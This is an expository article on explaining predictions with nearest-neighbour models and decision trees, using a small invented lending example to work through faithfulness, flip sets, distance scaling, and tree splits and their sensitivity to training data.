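# Self-explanatory models: explaining predictions with nearest neighbours and decision trees

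## What it means for a model to explain its own prediction

A self-explanatory model is a predictive model whose own decision procedure can serve as the explanation for its predictions. Many authors call such models inherently interpretable. The standard examples are nearest-neighbour models, which label a new case by finding the most similar past cases, and decision trees, which label it by putting it through a series of tests. Someone who wants to know why the model turned down a loan can look at those cases or tests. A neural network's prediction comes from a very long calculation that doesn't explain the result in this way, so an explanation has to be constructed afterwards using another method.

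### Training examples, features and labels

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function that takes an input and returns a prediction. Training sets the function's adjustable numbers from data. The models discussed below learn from a list of training examples. Each example has features, which are the facts the model may use, and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give.

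A small invented lending problem has all of these parts. Eight people have borrowed money. Their features are income and debt, both in units of 10,000, so borrower 1 had an income of 20,000 and a debt of 10,000. The label records whether the person repaid. A ninth person, whose label is not yet known, has applied for a loan.

| Borrower | Income | Debt | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | repaid |
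| 2 | 3 | 1 | repaid |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | repaid |
| 4 | 5.8 | 4.2 | repaid |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | defaulted |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | defaulted |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | defaulted |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | defaulted |
| New applicant | 4.4 | 2.8 | unknown |

The worked calculations for nearest neighbours and for trees start from these nine rows.

### Black boxes and post-hoc explanations

A black box is a model whose computation a person cannot follow. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), the function may be too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. Neural networks are too complicated to follow because a single prediction can take millions of multiplications (*Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook). COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again,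 is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand the model if the company published it.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model has made its prediction. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes several forms, including text written by a second model, heat maps of the pixels that most influenced the output, simple models fitted to the original model's behaviour around one input, and lists of similar examples.

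The last of these shows that the form of an explanation does not determine which sort it is. A nearest-neighbour model gives a new case the most common label among its neighbours, so a list of those neighbours is a record of the calculation. One can also print a possibly identical list beside a trained neural network's prediction, by finding the training examples whose internal representations are most similar to the input's. Lipton rightly counts this second list as post-hoc, because the network computed its output without looking up any examples.

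### Faithfulness and fidelity

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model used to reach its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing a person finds the explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper's example of the danger is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's real reasoning.

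Whether an explanation helps people is a poor test of its faithfulness, because an unfaithful explanation can help too. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because almost any summary of a complicated model will lose something. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the same view.

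Fidelity is a narrower quantity. It applies when one model imitates another, as in distillation, where a simpler model learns to reproduce the outputs of a more complex one. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. For an original model *f*, an imitator *g* and test inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

$$\text{fidelity}(g,f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,g(x_i)=f(x_i)\,],$$

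where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The practice is old: *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, traces the comparison of outputs back to papers from 1995. The vocabulary is less settled. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) lists a measure named "faithfulness correlation" under the heading of fidelity, and other authors use the two words interchangeably, so it pays to check what a given paper measured.

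An explanation can match a model's predictions with high fidelity and still be unfaithful to how the model makes them. Rudin again uses the example of predicting rearrest. Most models for this task do not explicitly use race, but they use age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. An imitator could therefore reproduce many of the predictions with a rule about race, but that rule would misstate the reason for them. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

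There is some evidence that language models agree more closely on their answers than on the reasons for them. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions and recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other. They then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompts and recorded how far the preference moved, which shows how much each sentence mattered. For every pair of models, they computed the squared correlation, which is 1 for perfect linear agreement and 0 for none. The median was 0.718 for the preferences and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions.

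Two models that both answer correctly will have similar preferences for that reason alone, which inflates the correlation of their preferences and widens the gap. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, this correlation fell from 0.66 over all the questions to 0.42 and 0.35 once Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by their true answer. When both models of a pair answered correctly, the gap could reverse. The models were also not trained to imitate each other. Still, the result makes it hard to infer that two models have the same reasons because they give the same answers.

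Fidelity is also distinct from accuracy, which compares a model's output with the true label. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 loan cases correctly and an imitator gives the same label as the network on 95. If there are only two possible labels, exactly one of the models is right in each of the 5 cases where they differ, so the imitator may be right on as few as 85 cases or as many as 95. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports that on several tasks of predicting a number, linear models closely imitated a neural network but predicted worse than it did, and sometimes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

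A simple model that makes the decisions itself needs none of this arithmetic, because there is no second model to match. The only questions are how accurate it is and whether people can read it.

### Explaining by examples and explaining by rules

Explanations also differ in what they contain. A feature-based explanation lists the parts of the input that mattered, a rule gives the conditions that the input met, and an example-based explanation consists of training examples. For the loan applicant, the rule could be that debt was above some limit, while the examples would be the files of earlier borrowers. Nearest-neighbour models naturally give examples. A decision tree can give both rules and examples, because its tests form a rule and it groups the training examples that passed the same tests.

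Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, argue for explaining predictions with examples. They note that people often reason by analogy, and that doctors and lawyers work from precedent. A person can also contest an example, since a past case may be mislabelled or a poor comparison. Su and colleagues observe that private training data rules out this kind of explanation altogether. A lender, for example, cannot show one customer another customer's file.

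They also state that an example-based explanation is fully faithful when it shows every training example the model used for the prediction. Showing fewer makes the explanation easier to take in but less complete. It can also make the explanation inconsistent, since the most common label among the examples shown may differ from the most common label among those used. A designer can instead build a model that uses fewer examples, which keeps the explanation short and complete but may reduce accuracy.

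### Rudin's case for self-explanatory models

In a 2018 article that did much to shape this field, Rudin argues that black boxes with post-hoc explanations are the wrong tool for high-stakes decisions such as those about parole or medical treatment. If an explanation matched the black box completely, it would be the same function, and nobody would need the black box. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. An imitator that matches the original on 90% of inputs gives a wrong account of the other 10%, and a person who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust any of its explanations.

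The 10% of cases where the two models' outputs differ may be the lesser problem, because anyone who can run both models can find those cases and withhold the explanation. Comparing outputs cannot reveal when the imitating model reaches the same answer from different features, so the race example matters more than the percentage. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, a later viewpoint article, adds a related complaint, citing findings that different post-hoc methods systematically disagree about the same prediction of the same model.

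Rudin also raises practical objections. Heat maps show which parts of an image a network relies on but not how it uses them, and the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look the same. The COMPAS score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to weigh it separately, but may not know that the score omits it. Long questionnaires also lead to mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if clerks mistype 1% of them independently, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

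The case for self-explanatory models partly depends on how well they predict. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data whose features are meaningful on their own, such as age or number of past offences. Rudin's main example is a list of three if-then rules, found by the CORELS algorithm, that uses only age, sex and prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, Rudin found that the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, but that being able to read the model and then repair the data improved performance much more.

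Rudin also has a theory of why this should be common. Finite data usually leaves room for many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. The theory does not provide a way to find that model. Rudin concedes that the search can be computationally hard and can take much expert time, but thinks the effort is justified where a flawed model could deprive someone of their freedom. Rudin therefore limits the policy proposal to certain high-stakes decisions, for which nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

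The evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features. Images and text are harder because a single pixel or word carries little meaning by itself. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, acknowledge that neural networks have the advantage there, and propose designing networks with readable parts. Su and colleagues combine nearest neighbours and trees with neural models because the simpler methods tend to predict less well than current neural models.

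### Lipton's objection

Lipton objects that people call models interpretable without saying what they mean. The word covers at least three properties. A model is simulatable if a person could work through its whole calculation by hand in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step makes sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it settles on a single solution. A model can have one of these properties without the others, and Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable. For example, a deep enough decision tree may be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

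Trees illustrate a further ambiguity that Lipton notices, between the size of the model and the work needed for one prediction. A full tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no tests has 2²⁰ end points, more than a million, yet any one applicant passes through only 20 tests. A loan officer could check those 20 and still not know how the tree treats other applicants. Nearest-neighbour explanations are harder to follow when there are many features. Anyone can compare the new applicant with borrower 3 on income and debt, but with a thousand features per borrower, the reader gets only two very long lists and the fact that the model rated the two people as similar. Even a short list doesn't help if the features themselves are unintelligible.

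Rudin's position is compatible with much of this. Rudin agrees that there is no all-purpose definition, and Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints chosen for the domain so that people can understand it more easily. Under that definition, a tree with a million end points is not interpretable because it fails to meet a sensible constraint. They add that such a model lets people decide whether to trust it, and that people may well decide not to. The remaining dispute is mostly over the empirical question of how often a model small enough to read is also accurate enough to use.

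The terminology has not settled since. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept", uses Lipton's three properties to sort its models, and limits the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable. In *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) list competing definitions in an appendix table. Jacovi and Goldberg, replying to Rudin, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. They give attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the words of its input, as a cautionary example. Researchers had treated the weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

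Explanations from nearest neighbours and decision trees are easy to verify, because the neighbours or the tests are the calculation. Readability has to be checked separately, and a model's individual predictions can be readable even when the model as a whole is not. *Methods Overview* calls only the very simplest models, such as very short trees, "entirely interpretable", but it treats a nearest-neighbour prediction about an image as fully explained once a person has seen the *k* similar images that produced it.

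## Explaining a nearest-neighbour prediction by its neighbours

A *k*-nearest-neighbour model (*k*-NN) predicts the label of a new case from the labels of the *k* training examples closest to it. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea to the *Book of Optics*, in which the 11th-century scholar Alhazen used it to explain how people recognise objects. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges formalised it in a 1951 technical report. The usual citation is Cover and Hart (1967), *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, which proved an upper bound on the method's error rate. Even the best possible rule makes some errors, because cases with identical features can have different labels. If the best rule's error rate is *R*\*, then with two labels and unlimited training data, copying the label of the single nearest neighbour has an error rate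 of at most 2*R*\*(1 − *R*\*). For example, if the best rule is wrong on 10% of cases, the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong on at most 18%.

### From distances to a vote

Training a *k*-NN model consists of storing the examples. The rest of the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a distance. The most common is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points.
2. Scale the features, so that none of them dominates the distance merely because its numbers are large.
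3. Compute the distance from the new case to every training example, and keep the *k* examples with the smallest distances.
4. Take a vote: the most common label among those *k* examples is the prediction.
5. Show the *k* examples, with their labels and distances, as the explanation.

In the lending problem, the applicant has an income of 4.4 and a debt of 2.8, and borrower 3 has an income of 5 and a debt of 2. The distance between them is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.00. With *k* = 3 and using the units in the table, the three nearest borrowers are borrower 3 (distance 1.00, repaid), borrower 6 (1.84, defaulted) and borrower 4 (1.98, repaid). The model predicts "repaid" by two votes to one.

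The vote is a weighted average of the training labels. Write *y*ᵢ = 1 if borrower *i* repaid and 0 if not. For a new case *x* and *n* training examples, the model computes

$$\hat{\eta}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,y_i,\qquad w_i(x)=\begin{cases}1/k & \text{if example } i \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest to } x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and predicts "repaid" if the result is at least ½. Here it is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

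A list of all *k* voters is a complete account of the vote because every other example has a weight of zero. A reader can redo the sum without seeing the other five borrowers, but can't tell from the list whether these three were the right voters. As *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out, a person can't easily check that an example is the nearest one without access to the whole set.

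### The distance is part of the reason

Suppose the lender records income in units of 100,000 and leaves debt in units of 10,000. Differences in income then become ten times smaller, and the distance depends almost entirely on debt. The table gives the applicant's distance to each borrower in the original units, in these new units, and after standardising, which means subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

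| Borrower | Label | Original units | Income in 100,000s | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | 3.00 | 1.82 | 2.06 |
| 2 | repaid | 2.28 | 1.81 | 1.47 |
| 3 | repaid | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 4 | repaid | 1.98 | 1.41 | 1.32 |
| 5 | defaulted | 2.41 | 0.31 | 1.78 |
| 6 | defaulted | 1.84 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 7 | defaulted | 2.24 | 2.20 | 1.31 |
| 8 | defaulted | 3.26 | 3.20 | 1.91 |
| Voters (*k* = 3) | | 3, 6, 4 | 5, 3, 6 | 3, 6, 7 |
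| Prediction | | repaid | default | default |

When income is measured in units of 100,000, borrower 5 moves from sixth place to first because their debt is almost the same as the applicant's, even though they earn less than half as much. The prediction becomes "default", although nobody's finances have changed. The prediction therefore depends partly on the distance measure, which the neighbours do not show. An applicant who saw only the files of borrowers 5, 3 and 6 could not tell that another choice of units would have produced a different list and a different prediction.

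The usual remedy is standardising, which makes the result independent of the units because a change of units changes the standard deviation by the same factor. In the original units, a difference in income counts as much as the same difference in debt. After standardising, a difference of about 13,500 in income counts as much as one of about 17,300 in debt. Neither rule is obviously the right way to compare borrowers. The lender can test both on past cases that the model has not stored, or have a neural network learn a distance, but should state the chosen rule alongside the neighbours.

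It also helps to list the first few examples that just missed the vote, because the voters alone don't show how close the decision was. In the standardised version, borrower 7 gets the third vote because it is about half a percent closer than borrower 4 (1.308 against 1.315), and that difference determines the prediction.

### Flip sets

A flip set is a set of training examples whose removal changes the prediction. In the original units, removing borrower 3 adds borrower 7 to the vote, so the voters become 6, 4 and 7 and the prediction flips to "default". Borrower 3 is therefore a flip set of size one. So is borrower 4, which means that a prediction can have more than one smallest flip set. Borrower 6 isn't a flip set, because that borrower's vote was already against the prediction.

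For a plain majority vote, Su and colleagues find flip sets by ranking the training examples by distance, deleting the nearest one with the predicted label, recounting the vote, and repeating until the prediction changes. With two labels and an odd *k*, this gives the smallest flip set, and its size follows from the ranking. The other label needs (*k* + 1)/2 votes to win. If the last example it needs is at rank *r*, bringing that example into the vote means deleting *r* − *k* closer ones. For the applicant, "default" needs two votes and its second example is at rank 4, so the size is 4 − 3 = 1.

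Flip sets can be much larger than the list of voters. Su and colleagues tried the method with *k* = 5 on two text datasets, using features from a language model. The first task was to detect toxic statements, with 6,980 training examples, and the second was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with 549,361. The method found a flip set for every test input, with a median size of 211 for the first task and 77.5 for the second. Removing all five voters would therefore leave most of these predictions unchanged, because other examples with the same label would take their places. This limits what a person can gain by contesting a neighbour. Su and colleagues note that a large flip set is hard to audit but can also be a sign of a robust prediction.

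These flip sets are exact for the vote, but they leave out part of the training data's influence. The language model was also trained on these examples, and Su and colleagues kept its features fixed when they removed them from the vote.

The recount is fast because a *k*-NN model needs no retraining. It took less than a second per input on the larger dataset. A neural network has to be retrained to measure the effect of removing neighbours. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) did this for 500 test images. For each one, they removed between 1 and 20 of the training images that a network represented most similarly to the test image, and then retrained the network from scratch. The predicted label changed for at most 1% of the images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and for 19–23% of the small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). On the photographs,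 removing one image had about the same effect as removing twenty, so much of the change may come from retraining rather than from the missing neighbours.

### Choosing *k* and the weights

A small *k* makes the prediction depend heavily on individual labels, some of which may be wrong or unusual, while a large *k* brings in examples less like the new case. When *k* equals the size of the training set, every new case gets the same prediction. Chen and Shah describe this as a trade-off between variance, which is how much the prediction would change with a different training sample, and bias, which is the error from averaging over dissimilar cases. Practitioners usually choose *k* by trying several values on examples held back from training.

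The theory also shows why more accurate predictions tend to need longer explanations. Chen and Shah give conditions under which the average label of the neighbours is close to the true average for cases like *x*. The number of neighbours required grows with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error, so halving the error takes four times as many neighbours. All of them must also be close enough to *x* to have similar outcomes, which takes more training data. Predicting a label is easier than estimating the true average, because the neighbours' average only has to fall on the correct side of ½.

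With two labels, an odd *k* prevents tied votes. In the lending data, using the original units, the labels alternate between "repaid" and "defaulted" throughout the ranking, so every even *k* gives a tie and every odd *k* below 8 gives "repaid" by a single vote. Two examples can also be equally far from the new case. Chen and Shah break such ties at random, whereas *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) resolves them in favour of the positive label. If the choice is random, the lender needs to record it, or a second run may produce different neighbours for the same applicant.

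Many versions of the nearest-neighbour method give closer neighbours more weight. If each vote is weighted by 1 divided by the distance, borrowers 3, 6 and 4 have weights of 1.00, 0.54 and 0.51, and the share for "repaid" rises from 0.67 to 0.74. The weights also affect the flip sets. Removing borrower 4 no longer changes the prediction, because borrower 3 alone (1.00) outweighs borrowers 6 and 7 together (0.99). An explanation of a weighted vote therefore has to include the weights.

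Another variant lets every example within a fixed distance vote, so the number of votes varies from case to case and can be zero. An ordinary *k*-NN model always finds *k* neighbours, even for an applicant unlike anyone in the data. In Alhazen's account, the observer could reject an object too different from everything seen before. A modern user can identify such cases by checking whether the listed distances are unusually large.

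### How many neighbours to show

Su and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off among accuracy, faithfulness and simplicity, with simplicity measured by the number of examples shown. When many examples vote on a prediction, showing all of them makes the explanation less simple, and showing only some makes it less faithful. Letting fewer examples vote may make the predictions less accurate.

Showing only some of the neighbours can mislead, even when only three vote. In the standardised version of the lending problem, the prediction is "default", but the nearest borrower repaid, so an explanation that showed only that borrower would contradict the prediction. Su and colleagues report a real case of this, in which the model labelled a statement about government services benign although the closest training example was labelled harmful. They suggest choosing the nearest examples whose majority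 agrees with the prediction. For the applicant, that would mean showing borrower 6 and leaving out borrower 3, who is about half as far away. The explanation would then agree with the prediction, but it would hide the best evidence in the applicant's favour. If there is room for only a few examples, it seems better to include the nearest one with each label and print the full vote count beside them.

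Using fewer neighbours may make little difference to performance. On their two text tasks, Su and colleagues found fairly similar results for *k* = 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so they chose 5. They suggest that the number of examples a person can manage depends on the type of example: three to five short social media posts may be fine, while a single scientific paper may be too much. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) similarly says that with a very high *k* a person can no longer work through the model's calculation.

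We can't say in general whether a *k*-NN model will be more or less accurate than other interpretable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested seven interpretable methods, including *k*-NN, on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking among them.

### When the neighbours are poor evidence

The best-known problem is that distances become nearly equal when there are many features. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, gives the standard derivation. The squared distance between two examples is a sum of *m* squared differences, one per feature. Suppose these are independent, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average distance then grows like √*m*, while the spread of the distances stays about constant, so that

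$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the distance}}{\text{average distance}}\approx\frac{\sigma}{2\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

For standardised features that follow a bell curve, the right-hand side is about 0.71/√*m*. Distances typically vary by about 7% around their average with 100 features, and by 0.7% with 10,000.

A related measure, the relative contrast, is the gap between the farthest and nearest distances divided by the nearest distance. For the applicant it is (3.26 − 1.00)/1.00 = 2.26. In simulations with 500 random points and up to 10,000 features, Lopez Fune found that as features were added, the relative contrast fell sharply and small disturbances more often changed which point was nearest. Some points also became hubs, appearing among the neighbours of a great many others. Signs of these problems in an explanation are almost identical distances and the same few examples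 appearing for very different people.

Real data usually has more contrast than this, because its features are not independent. Maghrebi, Eslami and Dayan (2026), in *A Power Law in Logarithm's Clothing*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of several datasets, roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby examples vary. It was about 46 for a million texts, each represented by 1,536 numbers. Even when contrast is low, the nearest neighbours can still be the right ones. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) constructs cases in which the relative contrast goes to zero but the nearest neighbour of a noisy point is still very probably the right one. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) likewise notes that *k*-NN remains reasonably accurate in high dimensions, where a complete loss of contrast would make its predictions random. Near-equal distances are therefore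 a reason to test whether the list of neighbours is stable, for instance by changing the input slightly, but not enough reason to discard it.

The relevance of the features matters more. *$d_X$-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) cites work showing that nearest neighbours stay meaningful as long as the number of relevant dimensions is comparable to the total. An irrelevant feature adds a term to every distance. Suppose the lender also stored the day of the month on which each person applied. If borrower 3 applied on the 24th and the new applicant on the 4th, the distance between them would jump from 1 to about 20. Standardising would shrink the effect but would still give the date as much influence as income. A sign of this problem is a neighbour who resembles the applicant mainly on irrelevant features. The list of neighbours doesn't show which features are responsible,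 so identifying them takes a separate method.

Mislabelled neighbours are easier to handle. Suppose every case near *x* truly has the same label, but 10% of the recorded labels are wrong at random. A prediction from a single neighbour is then wrong 10% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a vote of three and 0.9% for a vote of five. One error can still change the result of a close vote. If borrower 3 had in fact defaulted, the applicant's prediction would become "default". Someone who reads the file may notice such an error. For a similar check during development, Chen and Shah recommend looking at the neighbours of the cases that the model gets wrong to see why their labels lead to the wrong prediction.

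That kind of inspection requires examples that people can compare, and Barceló and colleagues share Lipton's doubt that people can compare examples with very many features. Even with readable examples, such as photographs or sentences, people may judge similarity differently from the model, and *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) warns that the neighbours can then confuse or mislead. If a reader can't see why an example is on the list, that is a reason to question the distance measure.

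A lender that must keep customer files private can still tell an applicant that two of the three most similar borrowers repaid. But the applicant cannot check whether those borrowers were comparable or correctly labelled, so the explanation loses most of its value.

### Storage and search

A *k*-NN model has to keep its training data to make predictions, and the simplest search computes the distance to every example each time. With a million examples of 1,536 features each, at four bytes per number, the model has to store about 6 gigabytes and read 1.5 billion numbers per prediction.

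Faster exact methods divide the examples into regions and skip those that are too far away. Chen and Shah report that the classic version, the *k*-d tree, works extremely well with few features, but that its search time grows exponentially with the number of features. When most distances are similar, the search can skip little and may scan every example.

Large systems therefore use approximate search. The most successful methods link each example to some of its neighbours in a graph and move along the links towards the new case. Their accuracy is measured by recall, the share of the true *k* nearest neighbours that the search returns. Maghrebi and colleagues tested eight datasets at fixed recall levels between 90% and 99%, and found that the computation per search mostly grew like *N*ᶜ, where *N* is the number of examples and *c* is between 0 and 1. This is faster than the growth many sources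 state, which is a power of the logarithm of *N*. If *c* were 0.3, ten times as much data would double the computation per search. Growth slowed on the two datasets that were largest relative to their intrinsic dimension. For a billion examples, the index alone took up 300 gigabytes to 1 terabyte and took several days to build.

An approximate search with 90% recall misses, on average, one of the ten nearest neighbours. The examples it returns still determine the prediction, so showing them is a faithful explanation. But the lender can no longer say that they are the ten most similar cases on file, and a missed case might have changed the result.

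## Explaining a decision tree's prediction by its path and its leaf

A decision tree applies a series of tests to a new case, such as whether debt is at most some limit. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, an end node that carries a label. The tests applied to the case are its path. The leaf also contains the training examples that had the same results on the same tests, and their most common label is the prediction.

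### Growing a tree

The best-known algorithm is CART (short for classification and regression trees), which the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. It works from the top down:

1. Put all the training examples in one group.
2. For each feature, list the possible thresholds, which lie halfway between neighbouring values in the data.
3. For each threshold, split the group in two and measure how mixed the labels are in the two parts.
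4. Keep the split that leaves the labels least mixed, and repeat the search within each part.
5. Stop when a part contains only one label, or when it reaches a limit set in advance, such as a maximum depth or a minimum number of examples.

The usual measure of mixing is Gini impurity. If *p*_c is the share of a group's examples that have label *c*, the impurity is

$$G=1-\sum_{c}p_c^{2}.$$

Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, describe it as how often one would mislabel a random example from the group by drawing a label at random from the group's own labels. It is 0 when all the labels are the same, and with two labels it is at most 0.5. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two parts, weighted by their sizes:

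$$\text{score}=\frac{n_{\text{left}}}{n}\,G_{\text{left}}+\frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n}\,G_{\text{right}}.$$

The eight borrowers start with an impurity of 0.5, because four repaid and four defaulted. These are some of the candidates for the first split:

| Test | Answer yes (repaid, defaulted) | Answer no (repaid, defaulted) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ≤ 1.5 | 2, 0 | 2, 4 | 0.33 |
| Debt ≤ 2.5 | 3, 0 | 1, 4 | 0.20 |
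| Debt ≤ 3.5 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 0.38 |
| Debt ≤ 4.6 | 4, 2 | 0, 2 | 0.33 |
| Income ≤ 4.5 | 2, 3 | 2, 1 | 0.47 |
| Income ≤ 5.4 | 3, 4 | 1, 0 | 0.43 |

Splitting debt at 2.5 gives the lowest score of all. The three borrowers below the threshold all repaid, so their impurity is 0. The other five have an impurity of 1 − (1/5)² − (4/5)² = 0.32, and 5/8 of that is 0.20. Among those five, a second split at an income of 5.4 separates borrower 4, who repaid, from the four who defaulted. Every group now has a single label, so the algorithm stops with three leaves:

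| Path | Borrowers in the leaf | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ≤ 2.5 | 1, 2, 3 | repaid |
| Debt > 2.5 and income ≤ 5.4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | default |
| Debt > 2.5 and income > 5.4 | 4 | repaid |

The algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the best split available at each step and never revises an earlier one. It may therefore miss a better tree whose first split looks worse. Other algorithms search for the best whole tree, but they need much more computation.

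### Two explanations of one prediction

The new applicant has a debt of 28,000 and an income of 44,000, which puts them in the leaf with borrowers 5 to 8, so the tree predicts "default". We can explain this prediction by the path, which is the rule that debt is above 25,000 and income is at most 54,000, and by the leaf, which holds four earlier customers who all defaulted.

The 3-nearest-neighbour model, using the units in the table, predicted "repaid" for the same person from the same data. Its voters were borrowers 3, 6 and 4, and only borrower 6 also votes in the tree. Each explanation is faithful to its own model. An applicant who received either one would learn how that model reached its prediction, but not that another reasonable model made a different one. Eight past cases aren't enough to show which model is right.

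We can treat the leaf as a list of neighbours. Chen and Shah write a tree's prediction as the same kind of weighted average that a *k*-NN model computes. Each of the *n* examples in the leaf has a weight of 1/*n*, and every other example has a weight of zero, so borrowers 5 to 8 each have a weight of ¼. The number of neighbours varies from leaf to leaf, and the algorithm has learned from the labels which differences between examples matter.

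Examples in the same leaf therefore need not be close in the ordinary sense. In the original units, borrower 8 is the farthest of the eight from the applicant but has a full vote, while borrower 3, the nearest, has none. Borrower 3 is on the other side of the debt threshold, which the applicant exceeds by only 3,000. A lender who shows the path should also show how narrowly the applicant passed or failed each test.

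A tree avoids one problem of nearest neighbours because changing the units doesn't affect its predictions. If the lender records income in units of 100,000, the threshold becomes 0.54 instead of 5.4, and everyone stays in the same leaf.

The two explanations also differ in what the lender has to keep. Su and colleagues point out that a finished tree predicts from its tests and leaf labels alone, so the lender could discard the training data. The path would still be available as an explanation. A lender who cannot show customer files can therefore give an applicant every test on the path, although some may be redundant in a deep tree. Explaining by examples requires the files, and a large leaf may contain too many to read. For such cases Su and colleagues suggest showing the leaf's most central examples, chosen so that their majority agrees with the prediction. The lender can choose these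 in advance, because the same examples vote on every applicant who reaches the leaf.

### What the leaf leaves out

Suppose borrower 5 asks the lender to delete their file. In the existing leaf, the vote would go from 4–0 to 3–0 and the prediction would still be "default". But if the lender regrows the tree from the remaining seven borrowers, the prediction changes. Borrower 5's debt of 3 was the lowest among those who defaulted, and the first threshold was halfway between it and borrower 3's debt of 2. Without borrower 5, the next debt above 2 is 4, so the threshold moves to 3.0. The applicant's debt of 2.8 is now below the threshold, which puts them with borrowers 1, 2 and 3, who all repaid.

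Borrowers outside the leaf also affect the path and the prediction. If borrower 3 had owed 27,000 instead of 20,000, the threshold would have been 2.85 and the applicant's prediction would have been "repaid". Yet borrower 3 has no vote on this applicant and would not appear in a list of the leaf's examples. The path includes a test of income only because of borrower 4, without whom the debt test would separate the labels perfectly.

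The training examples in a leaf fully explain its vote but not the tree's splits, which could change if an example were removed. A *k*-NN model whose distance is fixed in advance doesn't have this problem, because removing an example changes only which examples vote.

To measure what a training example contributed to a tree's prediction, we can remove the example and either regrow the tree or keep all the tests and recompute only the labels or values in the leaves. *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) calls the second method LeafRefit. The paper keeps the tests because removing an example either leaves a tree's structure unchanged or changes it abruptly, while leaf values change more smoothly. Keeping the tests also avoids the search for splits, which is often the slowest part of training. For borrower 5, however, LeafRefit would show none of the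 change.

The evidence on which method is better is mixed. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) compared retraining with methods that keep the tree structure fixed, on 22 datasets and using models that add up many trees. Removing one or a few examples and retraining often changed the structure of the trees. Retraining identified the single most influential example, as it must by definition, but the fixed-structure methods were better at finding a whole set of influential examples. This is probably because the jump caused by removing one example is a poor guide to the effect of removing several.

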